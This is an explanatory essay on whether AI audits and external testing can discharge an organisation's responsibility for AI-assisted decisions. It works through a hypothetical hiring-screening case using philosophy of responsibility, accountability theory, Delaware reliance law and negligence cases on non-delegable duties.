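# Whether audits and external testing can discharge responsibility for AI decisions

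## What audits examine and what responsibility means

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated standard. The auditor is meant to be independent of that organisation. Employers, lenders and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, and an industry now audits these systems. The practice borrows from financial auditing, from safety checks in aerospace and medicine, and from older studies in which researchers sent matched pairs of testers to landlords to detect discrimination. Some laws require audits, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Many organisations also commission them voluntarily, and may treat a pass as fulfilling their obligations to the people affected. Whether it does depends on what the auditors examined and what those obligations were.

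In a hypothetical case, an employer with several thousand applicants for its graduate posts licenses a screening tool from a software company. Applicants answer questions on camera and play short games on their phones, and the tool scores them on both. The employer interviews the people with the highest scores, asks a recruiter to look at the middle group, and rejects the rest without anyone reading their applications. Before the employer signed the contract, the software company gave it a report by outside auditors concluding that the tool had passed. One applicant scores low, receives a rejection by email the same evening, and writes back to ask why. The software company is the developer, the employer is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person, meaning someone about whom an organisation makes an AI-assisted decision.

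The case is invented, but ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes one much like it. ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, examined assessments that the company HireVue sells to employers for early-career hiring. In the use that ORCAA studied, the top-ranked candidates got an interview, the bottom-ranked were rejected and a human reviewer considered everyone in between. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that it had examined only one use and had not audited HireVue's algorithms comprehensively.

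The auditors base their conclusion on a comparison between groups. The common test in American hiring uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is the usual sign that a tool puts the less selected group at a disadvantage. The result helps the employer choose a product and gives the developer something to show its next customer. But a rejected applicant learns nothing from it about their own score, since a tool that assigned scores at random would also pass, given enough applicants.

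### Who audits, and what they look at

Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they examine. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, distinguished internal audits by a company's own staff, contracted audits by firms the company hires, and independent audits by journalists, academics and others with no contract with the company. ORCAA and the auditors in the screening case were contracted. The news organisation ProPublica was independent when it investigated risk scores in criminal sentencing in 2016. The institute also calls the three types first-, second- and third-party audits. These labels can be confusing because other writers call an audit "third-party" even when the auditors work by agreement with the company.

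Auditors outside a company tend to have less access to its systems. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, observe that outsiders can often see only a system's outputs, and usually only after its release. Employees can inspect the training data and advise the company to abandon a product before it harms anyone. All but one of these researchers worked at Google at the time, and they present internal audits as a complement to external ones. The weakness of an internal audit is the conflict of interest. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

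Some auditors seek both access to a company's systems and independence from the company. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a "cooperative audit" of pymetrics, a start-up whose hiring games resemble those in the screening case. A team from Northeastern University read the company's source code and documentation, which an ordinary outsider could not have done. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics staff, though the auditors state that the company altered neither their methods nor their results.

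Testing, auditing and certification are different activities that buyers can easily confuse. HireVue's own staff test each model for differences between groups before release. External testing is the same kind of examination done by outsiders, who don't need an agreed standard and may simply report how the system behaves. ORCAA's audit added an outside judgement about whether HireVue's process met fair-hiring standards. HireVue also held certifications, which are formal statements by authorised bodies that a standard has been met, but these covered data security. ORCAA took HireVue's word on security because it was outside ORCAA's expertise. A salesperson could truthfully describe such a product as tested, audited and certified, and a buyer could wrongly believe that somebody had certified its fairness.

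Auditors can examine the model, the application or the organisation. To audit the model, they typically feed in inputs, record the outputs and look for patterns of error or bias. To audit the application, they study the product in its setting, which in the screening case includes the employer's cut-off and its decision to reject the lowest group unread. To audit the organisation, they rely more on interviews and documents to examine its governance, including who approved the tool, who watches its results and who answers complaints.

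Passing an audit of a model does not show that every use of it would pass. A team led by Christo Wilson checked pymetrics' claim that every model it deploys meets the four-fifths rule when the cut-off is at the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores. Customers can choose other cut-offs, which can change the impact ratio, so the audit does not cover an employer that interviews only the top tenth. The team also did not examine whether the games identify good employees. Wilson explained in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel fully qualified to judge that.

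### Four senses of responsibility

The employer might answer the applicant's email by writing that the developer is responsible for the score. That answer is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain in which "responsible" means something different each time it appears. Karin Boxer reproduces it in her chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and a court held him responsible for the deaths.

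Role-responsibility consists of the duties attached to a position. The captain had to keep his passengers safe, and the employer has to select its staff lawfully and fairly. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides this sense into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and holds that an AI system can have only tasks. So the tool has the task of scoring, while any duty to treat the applicant fairly falls on people and institutions. The paper counts certification bodies among the institutions that can bear such duties.

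Causal responsibility is broader, and something can have it without owing a duty to anyone. The winter storms that the captain blamed, for example, can cause a shipwreck. On the test that Porter and colleagues adopt, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The tool's score and the cut-off that the employer chose were both causes of the rejection. If the employer would not have bought the tool without the auditors' report, the auditors were also a cause.

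When the court held the captain responsible, it was applying liability-responsibility, which concerns who may properly face a legal sanction or, in its moral form, blame. In the screening case, the questions are whether a court could order the employer to compensate the applicant and whether the applicant could justly blame the employer. Identifying a cause does not answer either question, because the auditors may have contributed to the rejection without doing anything for which anyone could penalise them.

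Capacity-responsibility, the sense the doctors had in mind, is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. The recruiter has that ability. Porter and colleagues assume that people have it and leave it out of their own list of senses. They argue separately that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do, and so are not moral agents and cannot be morally responsible for anything. Some philosophers worry that this leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

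In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) argues that Hart gave too little weight to capacity. Gardner calls it basic responsibility and understands it as the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. No rule or agreement can give that ability to someone who lacks it or take it from someone who has it. If he is right, the applicant can still sensibly ask the employer's managers "why did you do that?", however many auditors they hire. The managers may have a good answer, and the audit report may be part of it, but Gardner's view does not imply that they have a legal duty to reply.

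### Accountability to a forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote with European institutions in mind, but the definition fits companies well and has become common in writing about AI.

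Bovens's definition is demanding. If the employer puts the audit report on its website but ignores the applicant's email, it has been transparent but, on Bovens's view, not yet accountable, because publication alone does not bring scrutiny by a particular forum. If the applicant instead complains to a regulator that can question the recruiter, judge the answers and impose a fine, every element of the definition is present, even if the regulator ends up approving of what the employer did. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and another body may impose them. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot correct it, and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

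Auditors can be a kind of forum, since Bovens allows an actor to take on the obligation voluntarily and gives voluntary audits as an example. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents the pymetrics audit as accountability done well. By his own analysis, though, the auditors reached their judgement without a stage of open debate with the company, and the only sanction was publication of the results. The company would also have had thirty days to address any bad findings before the auditors published them. The forum was a university team rather than the job-seekers whom the company's models had scored.

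Bovens describes accountability as retrospective. An actor answers for what it has done, even if the prospect of answering improves its behaviour beforehand. The auditors in the screening case finished their work before the applicant applied, so the developer could not have justified this rejection to them. Someone still has to account for it, and the employer is the obvious candidate.

### What it means to discharge a responsibility

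Discharging a responsibility means ending it, and people use the word for at least four different kinds of ending. Suppose the applicant's low score was a mistake because the tool's software transcribed their regional accent incorrectly. This is plausible, because when ORCAA reported in 2020, HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents.

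Whether the employer fulfilled its duty depends on what the duty was. If the law required reasonable care in choosing and checking a tool, the employer may have fulfilled it even though the applicant was assessed inaccurately. If the employer owed each applicant an accurate assessment, it failed, however careful it was.

An organization that uses an AI tool may instead say that its duty passed to someone else. For example, its contract might require the developer to test the tool on regional accents every year. The developer then has the task of testing, but the organization may still be responsible if the testing isn't done. Lawyers call a duty non-delegable when its holder can have someone else perform it but remains responsible if they fail to.

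Excuse differs from both. As Gardner explains it, an excuse concedes that the conduct was unjustified and gives good reasons for the state of mind behind it. If the auditors had wrongly reported that they had tested regional accents, and the employer had no reason to doubt them, many people would not blame the employer. But the employer would still have rejected the applicant on a false score, and might still have to put that right.

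Finally, a rule might remove liability. A legislature might, for example, create a safe harbour, which protects those who meet a stated condition, such as using a certified tool. An employer whose managers knew about the accent problem and kept quiet could then avoid paying damages but still deserve blame. Conversely, someone can be obliged to pay when nobody did wrong. Gardner's example is an insurer that must pay for storm damage to a house.

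An audit report cannot by itself end responsibility in any of these ways. Diakopoulos pointed out in November 2026 that audits produce information, and that accountability follows only if some forum understands that information and acts on it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reaches a similar conclusion from a review of published audits of hiring tools. The report can help show that the employer took care, which bears on fulfilment, or that it had good reason to trust the tool, which bears on excuse. Moving a duty to another party or cancelling what the applicant is owed requires a contract, a law or a ruling. In the screening case, only the employer and the developer have the report, so the applicant, who has the strongest reason to question it, would first have to obtain a copy.

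## Which duties can be handed to someone else

The employer in the screening case owes it to its applicants to find out whether the tool is biased and to decide with some care whether to use it at all. If a rejected applicant asks why, the employer may owe them reasons, and if the rejection was wrong, it may have to reopen the decision or pay compensation. To work out what an audit report has done for it, the employer can ask of each duty whether someone else can do the work, and whether someone else can answer for it in the employer's place if it goes badly. The two answers can differ, and an employer that assumes they always match will overestimate what the audit has settled.

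### Seeing to it that something gets done

In *Government house utilitarianism* and a companion essay called "Responsibilities", the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains how a person can hand over work and keep the responsibility for it. He starts from the formula "A ought to see to it that X". Goodin calls this a duty when X is a particular action by A and a responsibility when X is an outcome, though lawyers call both duties. In his example, the outcome is a well-fed dog, and A may feed it, a neighbour may feed it, or it may find its own dinner in somebody's garbage. X can also be another person's conduct, as when a military commander must see to it that the troops attack.

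A must also have seen to it that the dog was fed. For Goodin, this means at least being satisfied that some process is at work that will bring the outcome about, checking from time to time that it is still working, and changing or replacing it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. Someone who does none of this has not fully discharged the responsibility, even if the dog gets fed by luck. Goodin thinks such a person should be called "irresponsible", and that this is a much graver charge than failing to produce the outcome.

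Testing for bias fits this account well. Applicants need a tool that treats them fairly and have no particular interest in who runs the calculations, so the employer can leave the testing to auditors. The auditors' report can help satisfy the employer that the tool was fair at the time of the audit, but the employer still has to check again when the developer updates the software or a different kind of applicant starts to apply. An employer that files the report and never checks again has been irresponsible in Goodin's sense, even if the tool stays fair.

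Goodin also observes that people can discharge responsibilities by degrees. Some responsibilities, like the dog owner's, have a fixed target that a person can meet. Others aim at an ideal that nobody fully reaches, so it makes more sense to ask how far a person has got. The four-fifths rule sets a fixed target. Meeting it is some progress towards treating applicants fairly, but fair treatment looks more like an ideal, since a tool that meets the rule for men and women may still mishandle regional accents.

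For some duties, it matters who acts. Goodin writes that a parent who made sure their child was well fed by giving it up for adoption would seem to have failed as a parent, or to have given up the role. He thinks public duties are rarely like this. A rich president is expected to see to it that hungry citizens eat, not to feed them from the presidential larder. This supports the case for delegating duties over AI, because most deployers are companies and public agencies, which do nearly everything through other people.

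How far an audit can discharge a duty depends on whether the duty is to try or to succeed. Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that many ordinary responsibilities are for results. A ship's captain, for example, has to get the passengers safely to port, "not just to try to do so". If the employer likewise owes its applicants an unbiased tool, a careful audit of a tool that turns out to be biased shows only that the employer tried.

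### The case for relying on experts

The best argument that audits and external testing can discharge responsibility is that any one person can know very little. A recruiter cannot read source code, and a hospital manager cannot check the statistics behind a diagnostic tool. If everyone had to verify everything they relied on, they would do most of the checking badly. It seems better for each person to do their own part well and trust others to do theirs, even where the work involves moral judgement.

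Henry Richardson's *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* (1999) offers a philosophical basis for handing duties to someone else. It concerns forward-looking responsibility, which means taking on a range of concerns for a period, as Richardson did when he agreed to watch his nieces while they swam. Moral rules are general, and people have to make them more specific before applying them. Richardson looks for a position between leaving the rules as they stand and letting each person rework them in pursuit of the best results, so he has institutions decide who should specify which rules. For example, when parents' control over their children's religious upbringing conflicts with the public interest in raising just citizens, he sees the US Constitution as giving the Supreme Court a pivotal role in settling who decides what.

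Someone has to specify what "fair hiring" means by choosing which groups to compare, at what cut-off, and how large a difference to tolerate. If each employer chose for itself, some would choose badly and others would pick whatever suited them. A recognised body of auditors might protect applicants better. On this view, an employer that set aside the auditors' findings on a hunch would be exceeding its role. The view holds that checking was properly the auditors' job, which is a stronger claim than an excuse, since an excuse would concede that the employer ought to have checked.

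Garrath Williams argues in *'Infrastructures of responsibility'* (2006) that institutions enable people to act responsibly as well as constraining them. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them, but it offers this to supplement individual responsibility, not to replace it.

In the screening case, it is hard to find the institution. Richardson's example is a court acting under a constitution, whereas the auditors had a contract with a software company. No legislature, professional body or applicant had asked them to determine what fairness in hiring requires. *The past and future of RRI*, an essay on responsible research and innovation, discusses Ravetz's quip that scientists claim the credit for penicillin while society gets blamed for the atomic bomb. The essay allows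 that such a division of moral labour might work out better for everyone, but holds that people can reasonably ask why it is a good one. A division that the developer arranged and paid for needs a justification other than the developer's convenience.

*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines a similar argument made for scientists. Some physicists and biologists produce knowledge that others could use to build weapons. On the division-of-labour view, expert bodies could assess those uses while the scientists continued their research. Douglas considers this the most promising argument for letting scientists ignore how others will use their work, but concludes that it supports only a very weak version of that permission. He points out that most people expect a manufacturer of household chemicals to think about customers who might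 turn them into illegal drugs. The employer has a weaker case for leaving such questions to others than the scientist or the manufacturer does, because it uses the product itself.

### Directors who rely on experts

American company law contains a working model of reliance on experts. Directors are in charge of managing a corporation but, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an open-access legal casebook, explains, nobody can expect them to verify every detail that people present to them. Subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* therefore provides that directors are "fully protected" when they rely on certain records and reports. For a report by an outside expert, it sets three conditions:

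- The director relies on the report in good faith.
- The director reasonably believes that the subject is within the expert's professional or expert competence.
- The corporation, or someone acting on its behalf, selected the expert with reasonable care.

These conditions are fairly generous. According to a 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which covers corporate law, Delaware does not require directors to inquire into an expert's report themselves, although Australian law does. The post quotes the leading case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which entitles a board to "good faith, not blind reliance". Delaware's Court of Chancery had limited the protection to disinterested directors when Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argued for extending it to interested ones.

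Suppose a legislature offered employers the same deal for audits of hiring tools. An employer that had received complaints about accents and said nothing would fail the good-faith condition. The competence condition would let an employer rely on the auditors only for what they were qualified to judge. It could cite the audit by Christo Wilson's team for pymetrics' impact ratios, for example, but not as evidence that the company's games measure ability. The selection condition would be the hardest to meet in the screening case, because the developer chose the auditors. The employer could probably make up for this by finding out who they were, who paid them and what they examined. It would not meet the condition if it just accepted the report from a salesperson.

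Even an employer that satisfied all three would get only part of what it wants. The Delaware rule protects directors in performing their own duties, but does not release the corporation from what it owes to outsiders. A board might sensibly follow bad engineering advice and have a complete defence when shareholders sue, while the company still has to compensate injured customers. Likewise, a human resources manager who relied on a good audit report may deserve no blame for an applicant's rejection, but the applicant's complaint was against the employer.

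### Duties that stay with their holder

In negligence law, people are generally liable for their own carelessness and not for what others do, as Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court case *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Someone who takes care in choosing an independent contractor is usually not liable if the contractor does a bad job. Courts make exceptions for duties they call non-delegable.

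The Supreme Court of California's *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) concerned a driver who had not been careless. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she came up behind Kathleen Maloney, who had stopped in a left-turn lane. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and had installed a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. About two weeks before the accident, Rath's husband had asked the same mechanic to inspect and repair the car after another collision, but the mechanic did nothing to the brakes. Rath had no warning that the brakes would fail and could not have noticed the problem herself, though a qualified person inspecting them would have.

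The court accepted that Rath had not been negligent, but held her liable anyway. California's Vehicle Code required drivers to keep their brakes in good working order, and the court ruled that drivers cannot delegate their duty to take reasonable care to do so. Its reasons were mostly practical. A car's owner benefits most from its use and chooses the mechanic. She can insist on one with enough money to pay for mistakes, and demand a promise to reimburse her. Her liability insurance also spreads the cost. The court also relied on two rules in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. One covers activities that threaten serious bodily harm unless someone maintains the equipment carefully. The other covers precautions that a statute or regulation requires for other people's safety.

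Much like an employer with an audit report, Rath had relied on a specialist, who had recently inspected the car and found nothing wrong with the brakes. The court's practical reasons also apply to the employer, which benefits from the tool, chooses its supplier and can bargain for an indemnity, while the applicant can do none of this. The two Restatement rules are harder to apply to hiring, because they concern physical safety and a rejected job application is not a bodily injury. They would be much easier to apply to AI that controls a vehicle.

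A non-delegable duty is still a duty of care, so its holder is liable only if somebody was careless. The court refused to make drivers strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody was at fault. In the Supreme Court of California's *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), decided the same day, a brake line had failed because of what an expert called "very amateurish" soldering, and nobody knew who had done it or when. The court held that the owner had to show that neither he nor anyone he had hired to repair or inspect the brakes had been negligent. It gave him another chance to do so, for instance by proving that the defect was there before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. If a court applied the same approach to AI, a deployer might have to prove that its auditors had been careful, but it would not have to pay for a fault that careful testers could not have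 found.

*Woodland* concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex in July 2000. The council that ran her school had hired an independent business, Direct Swimming Services, to provide the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The girl's lawyers argued that the council was liable for any negligence by either of them. The lower courts rejected that argument. The Supreme Court restored it but did not decide whether anyone had been negligent, because the parties still disputed the facts. Lord Sumption wrote that a school can usually delegate the work, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's". Lady Hale added that the school's responsibility is "not discharged simply by choosing apparently competent people to do it".

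Lord Sumption gave five criteria for recognising such a duty, leaving aside cases about highways and hazardous work:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. Prisoners and care-home residents are other likely examples.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect them.
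3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the contractor is exercising the defendant's custody or care of the claimant.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral matter.

Lord Sumption wanted to stop non-delegable duties from becoming an exception "eating up the rule" that organisations are not liable for their contractors' negligence. A school that only has to arrange a service, such as a taxi for its pupils, is not liable for a careless driver if it took care in choosing the firm. The legal scholar Glanville Williams had opposed non-delegable duties because he thought only the person at fault should pay. Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource work to contractors who may have little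 money or insurance. She imagined three girls hurt in identical swimming lessons. One attends a fee-paying school and can sue for breach of contract. Another is taught by the school's employees, for whose negligence their employer is liable. The third is taught by an outside contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she could not sue her school. Similarly, a patient should not lose protection merely because the hospital has replaced a nurse's observations with an AI service bought from a company.

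### Which uses of AI meet the criteria

A hospital might pay a company to monitor its inpatients with an AI system that alerts staff when a patient's condition worsens. The patients are vulnerable, they are in the hospital's care, and they have no say in who monitors them. Monitoring is part of the care the hospital has undertaken to provide. If the company carelessly set the alarm threshold too high and a patient was harmed as a result, the case would appear to meet all five criteria. An auditor's certificate might help the hospital show that the company had been careful, but showing that the hospital had chosen a reputable supplier would not help. A care home that outsources fall detection, or a prison that outsources the monitoring of prisoners at risk of suicide, would be in a similar position.

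The arrangement matters because the fourth criterion requires a contractor who takes over part of the care. If the hospital buys the software and its own nurses operate it, a court would more likely ask whether the nurses, or the managers who bought it, had been negligent. The *Woodland* court did not consider AI, and it is unclear when a software supplier would count as taking over part of a hospital's care of a patient. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision in favour of a hospital that had sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory, because the hospital was not treating the patient. A hospital that offers AI analysis of scans to other clinics' patients would probably avoid liability for the same reason.

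Hiring tools do not fit, because the applicant was never in the employer's custody and did not depend on the employer for protection from injury. The same is true of someone whose loan application a bank's AI system turns down. Welfare claimants are a closer case, since they may depend heavily on the agency and cannot go elsewhere, but they are not in its custody. Legislation may help them more. Lord Sumption noted that a body remains legally responsible for a contractor's work when a statute imposes on it personally a positive duty to perform some function. An agency with a statutory duty to assess claims might well be such a body.

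An employer does owe a non-delegable duty to its employees. English courts have long held that it must provide them with a safe system of work, and that hiring a competent contractor to design the system is no defence. A company whose warehouse staff work around AI-controlled forklifts would therefore be liable if its supplier's carelessness injured them. Oddly, this means the employer in the screening case owes a stricter duty to the graduates it hires than to those it rejects.

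The rejected applicant may not need the doctrine of non-delegable duty. The girl in *Woodland* needed it because the council had not taught the swimming lesson itself, but here the employer bought the tool, set the cut-off and sent the rejection. If the employer rejected the applicant because of their sex or ethnic origin, and the law forbids that, it is responsible for its own conduct.

### The discharge argument

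The case for the employer can now be set out in steps.

1. The employer's duty concerning bias is to take reasonable care that the tool does not treat applicants unfairly.
2. The employer cannot competently examine the tool itself, and auditors can.
3. Anyone in that position takes reasonable care by selecting a competent expert carefully and relying on the expert's findings in good faith.
4. The employer did this, and the auditors found that the tool passed.
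5. So the employer has fulfilled its duty concerning bias.
6. The employer owes the applicants nothing else in connection with the tool.
7. So the employer has discharged its responsibility to the applicants.

The reasoning up to step 5 holds if its premises are true, and sometimes they are. An employer that commissions a good audit of its own use of the tool, reads the report and acts on it has a strong case that it took reasonable care.

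Premise 1 fails when the deployer's duty goes beyond taking reasonable care itself. The hospital in the monitoring example had to ensure that its contractor was careful too, so choosing the contractor carefully was not enough. The premise also fails if the law requires a result, such as an accurate assessment of every applicant.

Premise 2 is largely true, but the employer knows better than any auditor which cut-off it uses, who applies and what complaints it receives. Premise 3 is most convincing when the employer buys the tool. After that, it needs Goodin's addition that the employer keeps checking.

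In the screening case, premise 4 currently fails because the employer did not select the auditors and may not have looked into them. It would also fail if the auditors had tested a different cut-off from the one the employer uses. This is the easiest defect in the argument to repair, since the employer can commission its own audit or question the one it was given.

Premise 6 is false in every realistic case. However good the audit, the employer still chose to use the tool, and it may still owe the applicant an explanation or a remedy. A legislature could limit the employer's remaining liability with a safe harbour, but the applicant would still have been rejected by mistake. A careful employer would do better to stop at step 5 and claim only that it has done what it should about bias, because that claim is much easier to defend and the employer can support it with evidence.

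### Whether outside review makes staff careless

Step 5 holds over time only if people inside the organisation keep watching the tool, and audits may discourage them from doing so. In *Ethics as a service* (2021), Morley, Elhalal and colleagues warn that external audits and fully external ethics boards could make a company's employees less sensitive to ethical problems, less skilled at handling them and less inclined to feel responsible. A recruiter might notice that applicants from one region keep scoring badly and say nothing, assuming the auditors have dealt with it. *Institutions and the Division of Ethical Labor in Science* (2022) describes a similar problem in research, where people see ethics oversight as external to their work and an obstacle to get past. Neither work measures the effect, so it is hard to know how common it is.

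Morley and colleagues reply that it depends on how a company divides the work. They propose that an independent board should write an ethical code in discussion with the people the company's systems affect, approve a list of testing tools, and audit the whole company's behaviour. Employees would decide what the code's principles mean for their own product and choose tools from the list. They would also have to publish what they decided, who decided it and why. Under this arrangement, outside review could make employees think more carefully about their decisions. A recruiter who must justify the cut-off in writing, knowing that an auditor will read the justification, has more reason to think about it than one who only receives a certificate.

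This is plausible, but when Morley and colleagues published the proposal, they acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether it would work in practice. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that had employed three of the six authors, was piloting parts of it. Meanwhile, an employer can cheaply copy the useful feature by naming a member of staff who must read each audit report and record what the employer will do about it.

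### Sorting the employer's duties

Auditors and consultants can advise the employer on whether to use the tool, but an employer that follows their advice has still made a decision. The developer can explain how the tool arrived at a score, and the employer can pass that explanation on, but the employer must be able to vouch for it. The employer can also arrange for someone else to bear the cost of a mistake. In an 1881 case that Lord Sumption quoted in *Woodland*, Lord Blackburn wrote that a person with a duty of this kind may demand an indemnity from a contractor, but remains liable to those whom the contractor's failure injures. An indemnity would therefore require the developer to reimburse the employer, but the applicant could still bring any claim against the employer.

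| Duty | What others can do | What the employer must still answer for | How an audit report helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias | Auditors or the developer can run the tests | Selecting them carefully, making sure the tests match its own use, repeating them and acting on the results | It is good evidence of care if it covers the employer's use |
| Decide to use the tool | Auditors and consultants can advise | Choosing the tool and the cut-off, and rejecting the lowest group unread | It informs the decision |
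| Give reasons | The developer can explain the score, and a contractor can draft the reply | Giving this applicant a true explanation wherever one is due | Very little, because it compares groups |
| Repair harm | The developer can correct the score, and an insurer or the developer can bear the cost | Reopening the decision, and paying any compensation that the law requires of it | It may help the employer defend a claim, but gives the applicant no remedy |

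## Who answers when a machine makes the judgement

After Ramona Rath's brakes failed, people could ask her mechanic why and blame him for doing the job badly. Nobody can question or blame a screening tool in that way, so when an organisation hands a judgement to a machine, there may be no one left who can explain the result or who seems to be at fault for it.

Machines also lack some of the discretion that people bring to delegated work. A recruiter can refuse an instruction that seems dishonest, and can make allowances on hearing that an applicant's microphone was faulty. A screening tool can take the fault into account only if its developer built it to receive that kind of information, a limit the Blog of the APA (2023) points out in discussing computerised loan decisions.

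### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described four barriers to holding anyone to account when computers take over work from people. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty conduct. The barriers make it hard to see who caused the harm or whether anyone was at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the barriers for machine learning.

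Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". If the screening tool transcribes an applicant's speech incorrectly because of their accent, the fault may lie with the tool's developer, the company that supplied its speech software, or a third company that collected the recordings used to train that software. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but technically feasible to trace a harm through such a chain. They recommend audits at each stage of development, because an audit of the finished product might reveal the accent problem without showing who introduced it. An audit also makes the auditors some of the people who might be to blame.

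Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a technical method for tracing harm caused by teams of AI agents and robots to particular instructions. Each agent signs its instructions, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, software changes or removes particular instructions and reruns the events to see whether the harm would still have happened. It grades each cause as 1/(x + w), where x is the number of instructions it had to change to avert the harm and w is the number of other events it held fixed. If either of two instructions would have been enough to cause the harm, each gets a grade of one half. The method gives exact results only if the system can be rerun exactly, and it misses any influence outside the recorded messages. Du and Chen intend it to inform human and legal judgement rather than replace it.

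The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were inevitable and nobody's fault. But Cooper and colleagues observe that new debugging tools can turn an unavoidable error into a negligent one, and audits could do the same. Once auditors routinely test speech software on regional accents, a developer can't easily blame an accent problem on bad luck.

People can also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that people can use a statistical guarantee to deflect blame too. In their example, engineers show that a system for detecting tumours is 94% accurate. If it performs as promised, they can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, although people decided that 6% was acceptable. An employer could use an audit similarly, by telling the rejected applicant that the tool's results were within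 the auditors' limits.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do, and some cite trade secrets when they turn independent auditors away. Kun contrasts AI with computer networking, where manufacturers have their equipment tested because customers won't buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some of their devices. An audit removes this barrier only if a contract or law gives the auditors access and makes somebody liable. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims could be compensated without first working out which of the many people involved was responsible.

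### The argument for a responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find the person responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines there is no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
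2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts.
3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that case.

The first premise combines a knowledge condition with a control condition. Matthias thought that one party usually meets both with ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But suppose a lift that learns from traffic in an office building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.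 Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he expected the gap to grow.

The argument applies less well to a screening tool if the developer keeps the tool fixed between updates. Testers can learn a lot about a fixed model by feeding it examples, even if they can't read its rules. If a tool keeps learning from each applicant, the test results start to go out of date as soon as the audit ends. Matthias also denied that statistics could settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, this is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

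### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process, which suggests that people can adapt it to new technology. The court in *Maloney v. Rath* did something similar when it held a driver responsible for a brake failure she could not have foreseen. But a court or legislature has to adapt the rules, and an applicant may be rejected before either does.

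Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a burden. A hospital might let a machine decide which of two equally ill patients gets the last intensive-care bed, sparing a doctor the choice. This seems reasonable for a few terrible decisions, but not for ordinary management decisions such as choosing between job applicants. A review on Jotwell notes that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so his argument would not by itself protect the hospital from a lawsuit.

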